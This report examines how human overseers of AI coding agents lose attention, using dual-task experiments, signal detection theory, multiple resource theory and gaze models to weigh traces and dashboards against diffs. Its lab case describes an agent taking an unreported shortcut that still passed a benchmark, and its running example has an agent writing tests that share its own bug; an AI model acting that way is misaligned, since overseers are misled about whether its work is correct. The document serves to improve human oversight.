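# Divided attention in the oversight of AI agents: how monitoring causes inattention and how to design interfaces against it

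## What a person overseeing AI agents has to watch

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes a goal in plain words, plans the steps and carries them out with tools. It may edit files, run commands, fill in web forms or buy things. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting its errors. Overseers judge the agent's output, which includes both what it produces and what it does, and most products now also give them a lot to read about the agent. Reading this can help, but it leaves less attention for everything else, just as watching one more instrument does for a pilot, a driver or a plant operator.

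A developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a function that totals a customer's charges and subtracts any refunds. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Manual mode the agent proposes each change and waits. The developer sees a diff, which shows the lines to be removed and added, with buttons to approve or decline, while updates arrive as the agent works. The same window has room for the chat, a terminal, a browser, the plan and the background tasks. A column of cards beside the chat shows what the session has changed, what it is running and how much of the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) is full. A view setting called Thinking adds the model's stated reasoning.

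Suppose the agent writes a function that adds refunds instead of subtracting them. The error appears in the diff as one character, a plus where there should be a minus. The plan has a sensible line about refunds, the tests pass because the agent made the same mistake in them, and the context card shows 34%. Everything on the screen except the diff looks fine and is more pleasant to read.

In this report, an agent's trace is the running record of its plan, stated reasoning and actions. A diagnostic dashboard is any display that describes the agent rather than its output, including the trace, status cards, confidence or risk scores, and alerts. An approval prompt asks the overseer to allow or refuse one action before the agent carries it out.

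The developer's job depends heavily on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the developer makes a stream of small decisions. In Accept edits mode, the agent applies its changes at once, and the interface shows a counter such as "+12 -1" as a prompt to read them later. In Auto mode, a classifier acts as an automated monitor, software that does part of the checking in the person's place, by reviewing actions in the background and blocking risky ones. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a similar arrangement, with an approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask.

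### Auditing, monitoring and steering

People can oversee an agent before, during or after a run. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, call these three kinds of oversight steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. Their cases come from a computational biology laboratory whose scientists were testing coding agents on ordinary lab work.

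Auditing is hard because there is so much to read, even though the log doesn't change while the person reads it. Passi and Singh cite a run in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a raw log of 7,230 words. Reading it to check the two city names would take about half an hour.

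Some errors don't show in an agent's output and can be found only in its log, so checking the answer isn't enough. In one of the laboratory's cases, the scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging each fly first and then the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's true mean, so the final numbers fell within tolerance and the benchmark marked them correct. Only a review of the agent's steps revealed the shortcut.

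A person monitoring an agent has to decide what matters while the plan is still changing, and soon enough to step in. Passi and Singh are sceptical of the scrolling log of tool calls that many products offer. They argue that it is easy to build but does little to help anyone notice that the agent has just kept a false piece of information. As a better example, they describe how a laboratory's lead researcher checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the front-to-back position of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so he could see at a glance whether the two curves moved in opposition. If they did not, something earlier in the analysis was wrong. Even this check could miss an error, because Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. An agent that moved data between them could shift every label by a single frame while the plot still looked right.

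Steering covers what a person decides before the agent starts, such as which folders it may touch, how much it may spend, which actions need approval and how much of the method to spell out. It can prevent errors that nobody would catch later. It also takes effort, and the biologists argued about how much to put in a prompt. The agent has to guess if the prompt says too little, but a scientist who writes a very detailed prompt has already done the thinking.

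Extra displays interfere most directly with monitoring, because someone who is distracted during a live run may not get a chance to go back to what they missed. An auditor who gets absorbed in the trace can still return to the diff afterwards, so unless there is a deadline, the auditor loses only minutes.

The EU AI Act will require much of this. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, monitor them for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In *Who wants to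 be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth objects that the Act does not address whether these people will have the attention to do this, or for how long. The clause on over-reliance partly answers his objection, but making overseers aware of a bias does not ensure that they have attention to spare.

### Four kinds of inattention

When an overseer approves the refund bug, a colleague may say the overseer "wasn't paying attention", which could mean at least four different things.

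The overseer may not be watching. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. This is not always a lapse, because someone who means to read the whole diff at the end loses little by looking away in the middle.

An overseer may also look at a change without evaluating it. For example, they might skim a diff to the code that handles refunds and approve it without asking whether a refund should raise or lower the total. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this with "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

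A conscientious overseer can also fail by looking at the wrong display, for example by closely reading the agent's well-argued paragraph about refunds when the important information is elsewhere. In the extreme case, called attentional tunnelling, someone stays fixed on one display or path and misses important events outside it, though to an observer they look diligent.

Finally, attention lapses over time. A person may catch an error in the first ten minutes and miss an identical one an hour later. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), includes long stretches of passive monitoring among the tasks for which people are poorly suited.

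The distinction matters because each problem requires different evidence and a different remedy. An eye tracker can show that someone looked away, or looked at the trace and never at the diff, but it cannot easily distinguish reading from staring. Experimenters can detect a lapse over time only by comparing early errors with late ones. Hallsworth contrasts the exhaustion of having too much to verify with the boredom of having too little to do. He notes that the same person can experience both on the same day, and that they call for almost opposite responses. A live trace might well keep a bored overseer awake while distracting them from the code.

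### When an extra display costs more than it gives

Adding a diagnostic display sometimes lowers the number of output errors that a person catches. The rest of the subject depends on when this happens.

Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cue is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. A new display nearly always improves availability, and it may improve interpretation when it explains why something is odd. If it does harm, it does so by making detection harder, since every new cue competes with the old ones for the overseer's time and gaze.

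Both effects can occur together. In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 100 errors, of which 60 are visible in the output and 40 only in the trace. An overseer who sees only the output catches 30 of the 60 visible errors. With the trace as well, the overseer catches only 24 of those 60, but also catches 12 of the other 40. The total rises from 30 to 36, while the number of output errors caught falls by a fifth. Whether the trace improves oversight depends on which errors do the harm. If most of the dangerous ones are wrong signs in the code, the trace makes oversight worse, and the overseer will have no reason to suspect this because they are catching more errors overall.

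### Dual-task experiments

Psychologists usually measure such a loss with a dual-task experiment, in which participants do each of two tasks alone and then both together. The dual-task cost is the drop in performance from doing a task alone to doing it alongside the other. In a study of oversight, the main task might be to read diffs that contain seeded defects, which are errors the experimenters planted so that they know what there is to find. If participants catch 80 of 100 defects when they only read the diffs, and 60 of 100 when they must also follow a live trace, the dual-task cost is 20 percentage points.

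For that number to be meaningful, experimenters also have to score the second task, for instance by asking what the agent has just done, because participants can protect their performance on the diffs by ignoring the trace. They have to limit the time as well, or the effect of divided attention will appear as slower work instead of missed defects. It also helps to add a condition in which the trace is visible but nobody has to follow it. If participants catch fewer defects in that condition too, the mere presence of the display is distracting. If they catch fewer only when they have to follow the trace, the problem is the duty to follow it, which a manager could remove without redesigning the screen.

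How much dividing attention hurts performance depends on which two tasks are combined. Multiple resource theory explains this in terms of the mental resources that the tasks share. Laboratory baselines may also overestimate how well real overseers perform. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user is already doing two jobs, pursuing their own goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy and judging whether each step is safe. Monitoring the agent's trace is a third task.

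### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

A fall from 80 caught defects to 60 can mean two different things, which signal detection theory can distinguish. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI output. Each decision has four possible results: flagging a bad action is a hit, approving a bad action is a miss, flagging a good action is a false alarm, and approving a good action is a correct rejection.

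From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA come two measures, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives in their usual form:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z converts a proportion into standard units, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells bad actions from good ones, and a d′ of 0 means the person is guessing. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the person is to call an action bad. Statisticians call a positive c "conservative", which is easy to misread in oversight because it means the person is slow to flag actions and therefore lenient toward the agent.

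The figures below are invented. Each row describes an overseer who has judged 100 bad changes and 100 good ones.

| Overseer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff alone | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| With trace, judgment blurred | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| With trace, more lenient | 60 | 40 | 8 | 92 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Flags almost anything odd | 95 | 5 | 48 | 52 | 1.70 | −0.80 |

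The two overseers with a trace catch the same 60 errors. The one with blurred judgment has largely lost the ability to tell good code from bad, as one would expect if the trace had used up the attention that the diff needed. The lenient one can still tell them apart as well as ever but has become less willing to object, perhaps because the agent's reasoning was reassuring. Rearranging the screen might help the overseer with blurred judgment, but it may do nothing for the lenient one, who needs a reason to object more often.

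The last row shows that a hit count alone can mislead. This overseer has the most hits in the table but almost exactly the same sensitivity as the person who reads diffs alone. The extra hits come from suspicion, which also leads the overseer to stop nearly half of the good changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of people who check AI-assisted work. A test that counts only hits rewards suspicion, so the scorer has to plant true but surprising statements among the errors and count false alarms on those. For short tests, the paper also recommends adding half a hit to the hit count and one to the number of errors, because a perfect score would otherwise make z infinite.

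There is no single correct criterion. The best one depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. If correct decisions carry no special reward, an overseer should flag an action once the evidence is more likely under "bad" than under "good" by this factor:

(share of good actions ÷ share of bad actions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If one action in 100 is bad and a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the factor is 99 ÷ 50, or about 2. An overseer with the sensitivity in the table's first row who followed that rule perfectly would catch about 67% of bad actions and stop about 11% of good ones. The overseer would miss the other third of bad actions even without being distracted, tired or careless. So if overseers catch fewer bad actions after a new dashboard is introduced, that alone doesn't show that the dashboard is at fault. Judging the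 dashboard also requires knowing the false alarm rate, how common the overseers believed bad actions were, and how harmful they believed misses and false alarms to be.

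## Why the output and the dashboard compete for the same mental resources

Many people can review a diff with music playing, but hardly anyone can review one while reading a second page of text. Effort alone doesn't explain the difference, because a dull page may take little effort to read. According to multiple resource theory, which the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens developed from the 1970s onward, interference depends on the kind of mental work as well as the amount, and two tasks interfere more when they need the same kind. Reading an agent's trace and reading its code both require sharp central vision and the mental resources that handle words and symbols.

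### From one pool of effort to four dimensions

In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens traces his interest in the subject to Daniel Kahneman's 1973 book on attention, which described mental effort as a limited pool that people can divide between tasks in any proportion. Earlier psychologists had mostly described attention as a bottleneck that lets one task through at a time. In Kahneman's account, a second task does harm when the two together need more effort than is available. If total effort were the only limit, the format of a dashboard wouldn't matter. A trace that took a given amount of effort would interfere with code review equally whether the overseer read it, heard it or saw it as a chart.

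Kahneman acknowledged in his last chapter that some tasks interfered with each other more than their difficulty could explain. Wickens then compared more than 50 studies of people doing two things at once. He looked at whether each pair of tasks used the same mental structures, and whether making one task harder hurt performance on the other. He used the term "difficulty insensitivity" for cases where it didn't. Those cases are hard to explain with a single pool of mental resources once people are working near their limit, because a harder task should use more of the pool and leave less for the other task.

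Wickens drew three divisions from this comparison and later added a fourth. One is by stage of processing. Perceiving and thinking share resources, while choosing and making a response uses others. An overseer can press a key to approve one change while starting to read the next, but will struggle to read it while still thinking about the previous one.

A second division, between verbal and spatial codes, applies at every stage. *Using Computational Cognitive Modeling to Validate and Advance Multitasking Theories* (Zhang, 2012) describes a 1968 demonstration by Brooks, in which people took longer to answer by pointing than by speaking when they were recalling a line diagram, but longer by speaking when they were recalling a sentence. *Codes and Modalities in Multiple Resources* (Wickens and Liu, 1988) also reports support for the division, from combining verbal or spatial decisions with a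 tracking task, in which people steer a moving marker.

Modality, meaning whether information is seen or heard, matters only for perception. In an early review, Wickens found that 13 of 18 studies favoured splitting two tasks between eye and ear over giving both to one sense. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) adds that the benefit was clearest when the visual displays were far apart, so some of it comes from not having to move the eyes.

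The fourth division is between focal and ambient vision. Focal vision, which depends mostly on the centre of the gaze, reads text and recognises symbols. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field and handles movement and orientation, which is how a driver can glance down at the radio and stay in lane. An overseer can't read a trace with ambient vision, so putting the trace at the edge of the screen doesn't let them follow it while reading code.

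Wickens chose these four divisions partly because they match known differences in brain anatomy and partly because they match choices designers make, such as text or tones, graphs or digits, keyboard or voice. He doesn't claim that tasks on opposite sides of a division combine perfectly. A spoken trace and a written diff use different senses, but the overseer still has to perceive both and understand them as language.

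### How the model calculates interference

*Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference* (Horrey and Wickens, 2003) turned the theory into a calculation, so that car designers could compare in-car displays before running slow simulator trials. The calculation starts with a rating of each task's demand on eight resources. A rating of 0 means the task doesn't use the resource, 1 means it uses some, and 2 or more means the task is harder. The eight ratings form the task's demand vector. For instance, driving an easy road at night instead of by day might raise the perceptual rating from 1 to 2 and leave the others unchanged. The sum of all the ratings for both tasks is the total demand, D.

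The next step uses a conflict matrix, which has a value for every pair of resources. A value of 0 would mean that two tasks can be done together without loss, and 1 means that they can't be done together at all. Horrey and Wickens set the default to 0.2 because they assumed that doing two things at once always reduces performance somewhat. They set the value for two vocal responses to 1, because nobody can speak two sentences at once. Their matrix is shown below, and its empty half would repeat the values in the filled half.

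| | Focal vision | Ambient vision | Spatial sound | Verbal sound | Spatial cognition | Verbal cognition | Manual response | Vocal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal vision | 0.8 | | | | | | | |
| Ambient vision | 0.6 | 0.8 | | | | | | |
| Spatial sound | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | | | | | |
| Verbal sound | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | | | | |
| Spatial cognition | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | | | |
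| Verbal cognition | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Manual response | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| Vocal response | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A cell counts if one task makes any demand on its row and the other makes any demand on its column. The conflict score, C, is the sum of the cells that count:

C = Σ m(i, j), over all pairs where a(i) > 0 and b(j) > 0

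Here a(i) is one task's demand on resource i, b(j) is the other task's demand on resource j, and m(i, j) is the matrix value. The size of a nonzero demand doesn't affect C. If a trace becomes twice as hard to follow, D rises but C stays the same.

Horrey and Wickens then rescale both scores so that each runs from 0 for the easiest combination under comparison to 1 for the hardest. Total interference is the sum of the rescaled scores:

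I = D′ + C′

This total doesn't show which task will suffer, because that depends on how the person divides resources between them. An overseer who treats the diff as the primary task will probably lose track of the trace, which may be harmless. If the trace is more absorbing, their review of the diff suffers instead.

### Four dashboards beside a diff

To apply the model to code review, suppose that reading a diff demands 2 of focal vision, 2 of verbal cognition, and 1 of manual response for scrolling and clicking. Its total demand is 5. The overseer also has to follow one of four dashboards:

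- a text trace (focal vision 2, verbal cognition 2)
- a graph of the agent's activity (focal vision 2, spatial cognition 2)
- a spoken trace (verbal sound 2, verbal cognition 2)
- a bare tone (spatial sound 1, since it carries no words).

These vectors are illustrative, not measured. The text, graph and speech each have a demand of 4, so any difference between them comes from conflict alone.

| Dashboard | Resource it uses | Conflict with focal vision | Conflict with verbal cognition | Conflict with manual response | Row sum | C |
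|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text trace | Focal vision | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | |
| | Verbal cognition | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Graph | Focal vision | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | |
| | Spatial cognition | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Speech | Verbal sound | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 | |
| | Verbal cognition | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Tone | Spatial sound | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

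Total demand is 9 with the text, graph or speech and 6 with the tone. Linear rescaling gives total interference of 1.90 for the text trace, 2.00 for the graph, 1.71 for speech and 0 for the tone. The zero means only that the tone interferes least of the four, so it may still interfere. Adding a fifth dashboard could change every interference score.

Speaking the trace instead of printing it lowers the conflict score by 0.4 and does not change the demand. Replacing the trace with a tone lowers the conflict score by 1.9 and the demand by 3. The overseer benefits much more from not having to follow a trace during the review than from getting the same trace in another format.

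That result depends on the tone staying simple. Speech and the tone have the same average conflict per cell, 0.5, but the tone scores lower because it uses one resource and speech uses two. If the tone makes the developer wonder what the agent has just done, it also uses verbal cognition, which raises its conflict score by 1.7 to 3.2, slightly worse than speech. A tone also can't convey the information in a trace. By these scores, an overseer who needs that information would do better to read the trace before or after the diff.

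### Why the graph comes out worst

The graph's score is odd because reading a graph should interfere less with reading code than reading the text trace does. Horrey and Wickens adapted their matrix from Wickens's *Multiple Resources and Performance Prediction* (2002), in which tasks interfere more when they share a processing code, such as verbal or spatial. Reading program code and reading a text trace are both mostly verbal, while reading a graph is mostly spatial.

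The problem is probably the labelling of the two visual channels. In the printed matrix, focal vision has the same values as spatial sound, conflicting more with spatial cognition (0.7) than with verbal cognition (0.5), and ambient vision has the same values as verbal sound. But a footnote in the same paper has it the other way round, with ambient vision as essentially spatial and focal vision as the channel for objects and symbols. The numbers would make sense if "focal" and "ambient" had originally stood for visual-spatial and visual-verbal input. In 2008, Wickens wrote that the version of the model in the driving study didn't include separate focal and ambient channels, which supports this explanation.

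Swapping the values for focal and ambient vision puts the text trace above the graph. A simpler version of the model, which Wickens describes in the 2008 article, does the same without a matrix. It scores each task 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, then adds one point for each of the four dimensions on which the tasks overlap, for a total from 0 to 8. The scores in the last column below are based on rating the tone as easy and everything else as difficult.

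| Dashboard | Conflict, matrix as printed | Conflict, focal and ambient values exchanged | Total on the 0–8 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text trace | 3.4 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Graph | 3.6 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Speech | 3.0 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Tone | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |

The tone scores lowest and speech does no worse than the text trace with every method, but the graph's rank depends on the method. A difference of 0.2 in this matrix is too small to justify choosing a graph over a text trace, or rejecting one.

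### The driving test

Horrey and Wickens checked their predictions against data from 25 drivers in a wrap-around simulator. The drivers drove on city streets, straight rural roads and curved rural roads while reading back phone numbers of 4, 7 or 10 digits. The numbers appeared on a head-up display 7 degrees below the horizon, appeared on a screen near the console 38 degrees away, or came through the car's speakers. The experiment combined each kind of road with each way of presenting the numbers, which made nine combinations. The experimenters told drivers to prioritize controlling the car safely and avoiding hazards.

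The model accounted for 98% of the variance in how much the second task slowed responses to road hazards, and 85% of the variance in how much the phone task slowed down (Wickens's 2008 article gives 92% for the in-car task). It accounted for only 2% of the variance in lane keeping.

The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. Hazards were rare, so the researchers averaged over the roads, which left only three data points, one per display. A straight line has two free parameters, so three points barely test it. Three points of pure noise would fit a line that well, sloping up or down, about one time in eleven.

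The published vectors also show that the experiment barely tested the conflict matrix. All three roads used the same four resources in different amounts, and the two visual displays used the same three resources in different amounts. Since C ignores amounts, it could take only two values across the nine combinations, one for visual displays and one for sound. Every other difference in the predictions came from the demand ratings the researchers assigned. *Predictive Performance Models and Multiple Task Performance* (Wickens, Larish and Contorer, 1989), based on an earlier helicopter simulation, had concluded that the most important assumption in such models is how they code each task's demand. An analyst who misjudges how hard it is to follow a trace will get the wrong answer even if the conflict matrix is correct.

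Horrey and Wickens think the prediction failed for lane keeping because the drivers protected it, so performance declined elsewhere. Part of the decline was in hazard response, although the drivers had been told to prioritize hazards too. An experimenter who measured only lane keeping would have found almost no difference between the displays. An overseer might likewise answer every approval prompt quickly while getting worse at noticing that a refund has the wrong sign.

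### Sound, pace and distance

Later experiments tested whether moving a task from the eyes to the ears helps as much as the theory implies. El Iskandarani, Bolton and Riggs (2025), in *Multitasking Tug-of-War*, had people in virtual reality track a moving object while detecting signals that they either saw or heard. In one experiment they made detection harder by presenting signals faster. Doing both tasks at once then impaired detection more, whether people saw or heard the signals, but its effect on tracking didn't change. In another they made the signals harder to tell apart from distractors, and the impairment grew only when the signals were visual.

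So hearing helped people with signals that were hard to distinguish, but not with signals that came too fast. A live trace is often hard to follow because of its pace. If an agent takes several actions while the overseer is reading one function, a synthetic voice reading out the actions will probably leave the overseer just as far behind. The detection tasks were much simpler than following an agent's plan, though, and they didn't have the problem that a listener can't glance back at a spoken sentence.

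The distance between two displays also affects interference. The matrix has no term for the angle between displays, so Horrey and Wickens could represent the far console display only by giving it a higher visual demand. El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for visual separation in *A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR*. They fitted their model to data from 39 people who did a tracking task and a digit task together. Adding resource conflict to a version based on demand alone improved the fit, and adding the separation penalty improved it again. Interference was greater in the digit task, which suggests that people gave priority to tracking. When a diff and a trace are at opposite ends of a wide monitor, they therefore compete for focal vision and the overseer also has to move their eyes between them, which affects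 where they look and for how long.

Wickens and colleagues compared changing how information was presented with removing a task. They had 36 student pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two. The pilots steered to set points, searched a camera image for other targets on the ground, and watched gauges for system failures. One group did everything by eye and hand, another heard the failure alarms and flight instructions, and a third had an autopilot to hold the course.

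Pilots who heard the alarms noticed failures in less than half the time the baseline group took, but the alarms made no reliable difference to how many ground targets they found. With two drones, pilots who had the autopilot detected 79% of the targets that came into view, against 52% for those who steered by hand. The autopilot didn't make pilots reliably faster at noticing failures. The alarms helped pilots notice the failures they signaled, while the autopilot took over one job and left pilots more able to do a different one. An overseer whose main worry is errors in the code would want another job taken away, rather than its information presented in a different format.

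A spoken message or alarm can also pull attention away from a continuous visual task, an effect that the matrix leaves out and that Wickens and his colleagues call auditory preemption. They cite a flight study in which spoken air traffic instructions made pilots worse at watching for traffic, at holding their course, and at the communications task itself.

### When the trace is evidence about the output

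The advice to spread information across different resources assumes that the overseer has two separate tasks, but the trace often matters because it helps the overseer judge the code. If the plan is to subtract refunds from the total and the diff adds them, the overseer has to hold both in mind to notice the contradiction.

Wickens and Boles (1983) argued in *The Limits of Multiple Resource Theory* that spreading information across separate mental resources helps less when people have to combine it. Their example is an air traffic controller, who needs all the aircraft on one visual display. Showing half of them as dots and listing the other half as coordinates would spread the load across spatial and verbal resources, but it would make the controller's job much harder.

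In *The Limits of Multiple Resource Theory in Display Formatting*, Wickens, Boles and colleagues showed 24 people pairs of numbers, with each number appearing either as a word or as the height of a bar. Some participants judged separately whether one number was above 5 and whether the other was odd. They responded faster when one number was a word and the other a bar, as multiple resource theory predicts. Others had to decide whether the two numbers added up to more than 10, and mixing the formats did not help them. A third group, who had to decide whether either number was above 5, responded faster when both numbers had the same format.

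In a second experiment, eight students watched two simulated systems, each with two inputs that determined an output, and had to detect when one system stopped following its rule. The display showed the values either as separate bars or as the corners of a single shape. When the systems added their inputs, the students detected failures in 3.9 seconds with the shape and 5.1 seconds with the bars. When the systems multiplied their inputs, the times were 3.0 and 4.4 seconds. The two displays took up the same visual angle, so shorter eye movements can't explain the faster detection.

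Whether a trace should be near the code therefore depends on how the overseer uses it. Following a running commentary on which file the agent will open next is a separate task from checking the code, so the commentary can safely appear elsewhere or later. But a line of the plan that states what a function should do is evidence about that function, and the overseer compares the two. If the interface read that line aloud, its score in the matrix would fall, but the comparison would become harder because the overseer would have to remember the spoken rule while checking it against text. This is a serious gap in the worked example above, which treats every dashboard as a separate task.

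Similarity can also cause confusion. Wickens notes that two tasks that both use digits interfere because people mix up the digits, not because mental resources are limited. People might also mix up code in a trace that describes three discarded versions of a function, all with the same variable names as the final one. Someone could remember seeing the correct line and not realise that it was in an earlier draft.

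### Bottlenecks and threads

Other psychologists explain dual-task interference without Wickens's four dimensions. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which people respond to two signals in quick succession. The closer together the signals, the longer the second response takes. Pashler (1994) attributes this delay to a central bottleneck, meaning that people can perceive two things at once but can select only one response at a time. If so, a spoken trace would still delay an overseer's review whenever it called for a decision, even though it leaves the eyes free.

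*Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001) challenged the idea that this bottleneck is permanent, with evidence that people can sometimes do two simple tasks together with almost no loss in performance. Zhang reviews computer models that reproduce many of the delays without any limit on decisions. Instead, these models can prepare only one action at a time for each kind of movement, such as hand movements. In one experiment, people tracked a target while pressing keys to show which way an arrow pointed. Wickens had attributed the interference between the tasks to their shared spatial code, but a model in which both tasks compete for the hands also reproduced it. Competition for the hands matters less in oversight, where the overseer mostly reads and only occasionally clicks.

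*Threaded Cognition* (Salvucci and Taatgen, 2008) proposes that the mind has several separate resources and one central bottleneck. It compares the mind to a cook filling several orders. Fish can bake while pasta boils, but two dishes that need the oven at different temperatures have to take turns. The cook can start only one step at a time, so when the oven and the pot are ready together, one waits. Vision, hearing, memory and the hands are like the kitchen equipment, and the cook is a central "procedural resource" that directs them one step at a time. Memory can retrieve only one item at a time, so an overseer trying to recall a refund rule couldn't simultaneously recall what the agent had planned two steps earlier. Practice reduces the load on the procedural resource because a familiar skill no longer depends on looking up memorised instructions. A live trace should therefore interfere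 more with the work of new overseers than with that of experienced ones.

The drone study tested several accounts on the same data and found that each explained part of it. If people dealt strictly with one task at a time, a new task should have taken one second longer to finish for every second earlier it arrived. The researchers found no such relation, although pilots who switched quickly between tasks could have produced the same result. A simple sum of task demands, similar to Kahneman's single pool, predicted some measures well. Over the six conditions, it correlated at 0.93 with how many ground targets pilots detected, but at only 0.18 with how long they took to notice failures, where the difference between sight and sound mattered most.

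These theories differ on how much a spoken trace would interfere with code review, but none of them allows for an overseer reading two different passages at once. The case against making people follow a text trace while they check a diff is therefore stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

The model can't show how much harm the trace does. Wickens says that it compares designs and can't determine whether a level of performance is acceptable. It also applies only when the tasks together exceed what the person can handle, and psychologists have no single scale on which to mark that limit, the "red line" of workload. An overseer with a slow agent and a five-line diff may follow the trace with no loss of performance, while the same screen causes missed errors when the agent speeds up. The score is 3.4 in both cases. To learn how many bugs overseers miss because of the trace, a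 team has to plant bugs and count how many go unnoticed.

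## Reading an agent's trace beside its work

An overseer can read only one panel at a time, and the multiple resource model doesn't predict which one they will look at. Aviation psychologists developed a separate model to predict how people divide their gaze among displays such as cockpit instruments.

### What makes people look at one panel

The model is called SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, added it to MIDAS, a program that simulates pilots and other operators at work. They give it in this form:

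P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

AOI stands for "area of interest", such as one instrument or panel, and P(AOI) is the likelihood that the person will look there. Each capital letter on the right stands for a property of the display, and the lower-case letters are weights for how strongly each property influences the person.

- Salience (S) is how much an event stands out. In MIDAS the analyst rates it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing.
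- Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes to the panel, and it is the only term that lowers the score. MIDAS divides the angle to the panel by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy (EX) is how often the person expects something new to appear there. Analysts estimate it from how often the display changes, but predictable change doesn't count. A pilot in a controlled descent knows that the altimeter will keep falling at the same rate and has little reason to keep checking it.
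- Value (V) is how much the panel matters to the person's tasks. The analyst multiplies the importance of each task by the panel's relevance to it and adds up the results.

In one example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display is relevant only to the second task, at 0.4, so its value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

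The same method works for a diff and a trace, here with invented ratings. Suppose finding errors in the code has an importance of 0.8 and keeping up with the agent has an importance of 0.2. The diff has a relevance of 1 to the first task and 0.33 to the second, and the trace has a relevance of 0.33 to the first and 1 to the second. The overseer is looking at the approve button, which is 18 degrees from each panel. The diff no longer changes, while the trace scrolls quickly. All the weights are 1, and salience is left out for now.

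| Panel | Value | Expectancy | Effort | Score | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | 0.87 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 34% |
| Scrolling trace | 0.47 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.27 | 66% |

The scores can exceed 1, so they aren't probabilities. The last column shows each score as a share of the total. The diff is nearly twice as valuable as the trace but gets only about a third of the looks, because nothing new appears in it. If each new line in the trace also counts as a salient event rated 1, the diff's share falls to 23%.

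Stopping the scrolling helps more than moving the panel. Freezing the trace, with salience again left out, raises the diff's share to 71%. Moving the trace 90 degrees away while it still scrolls gives the diff 59%. A disciplined overseer could compensate by giving value more weight, but would have to weight it two and a half times as heavily as expectancy just to look at both panels equally often.

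These figures depend on the ratings, and the model suits a diff less well than it suits a cockpit. Unlike an airspeed, which a pilot can read in one glance, a function takes many glances in sequence to read, and an overseer may lose their place each time they look away. Counting looks could therefore understate the harm.

### Attentional tunnelling

People sometimes look in the right direction and still miss what is there. Much of the evidence comes from studies of head-up displays, which project flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. The pilot can see the symbols and the runway together without looking down at the instruments.

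In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (1980), Fischer, Haines and Price tested a head-up display with eight airline pilots. The pilots flew simulated approaches in a Boeing 727, 18 with the head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments, in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear. When an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and less than 2 seconds without it. The obstacle was in the same part of the view as the symbols they were reading.

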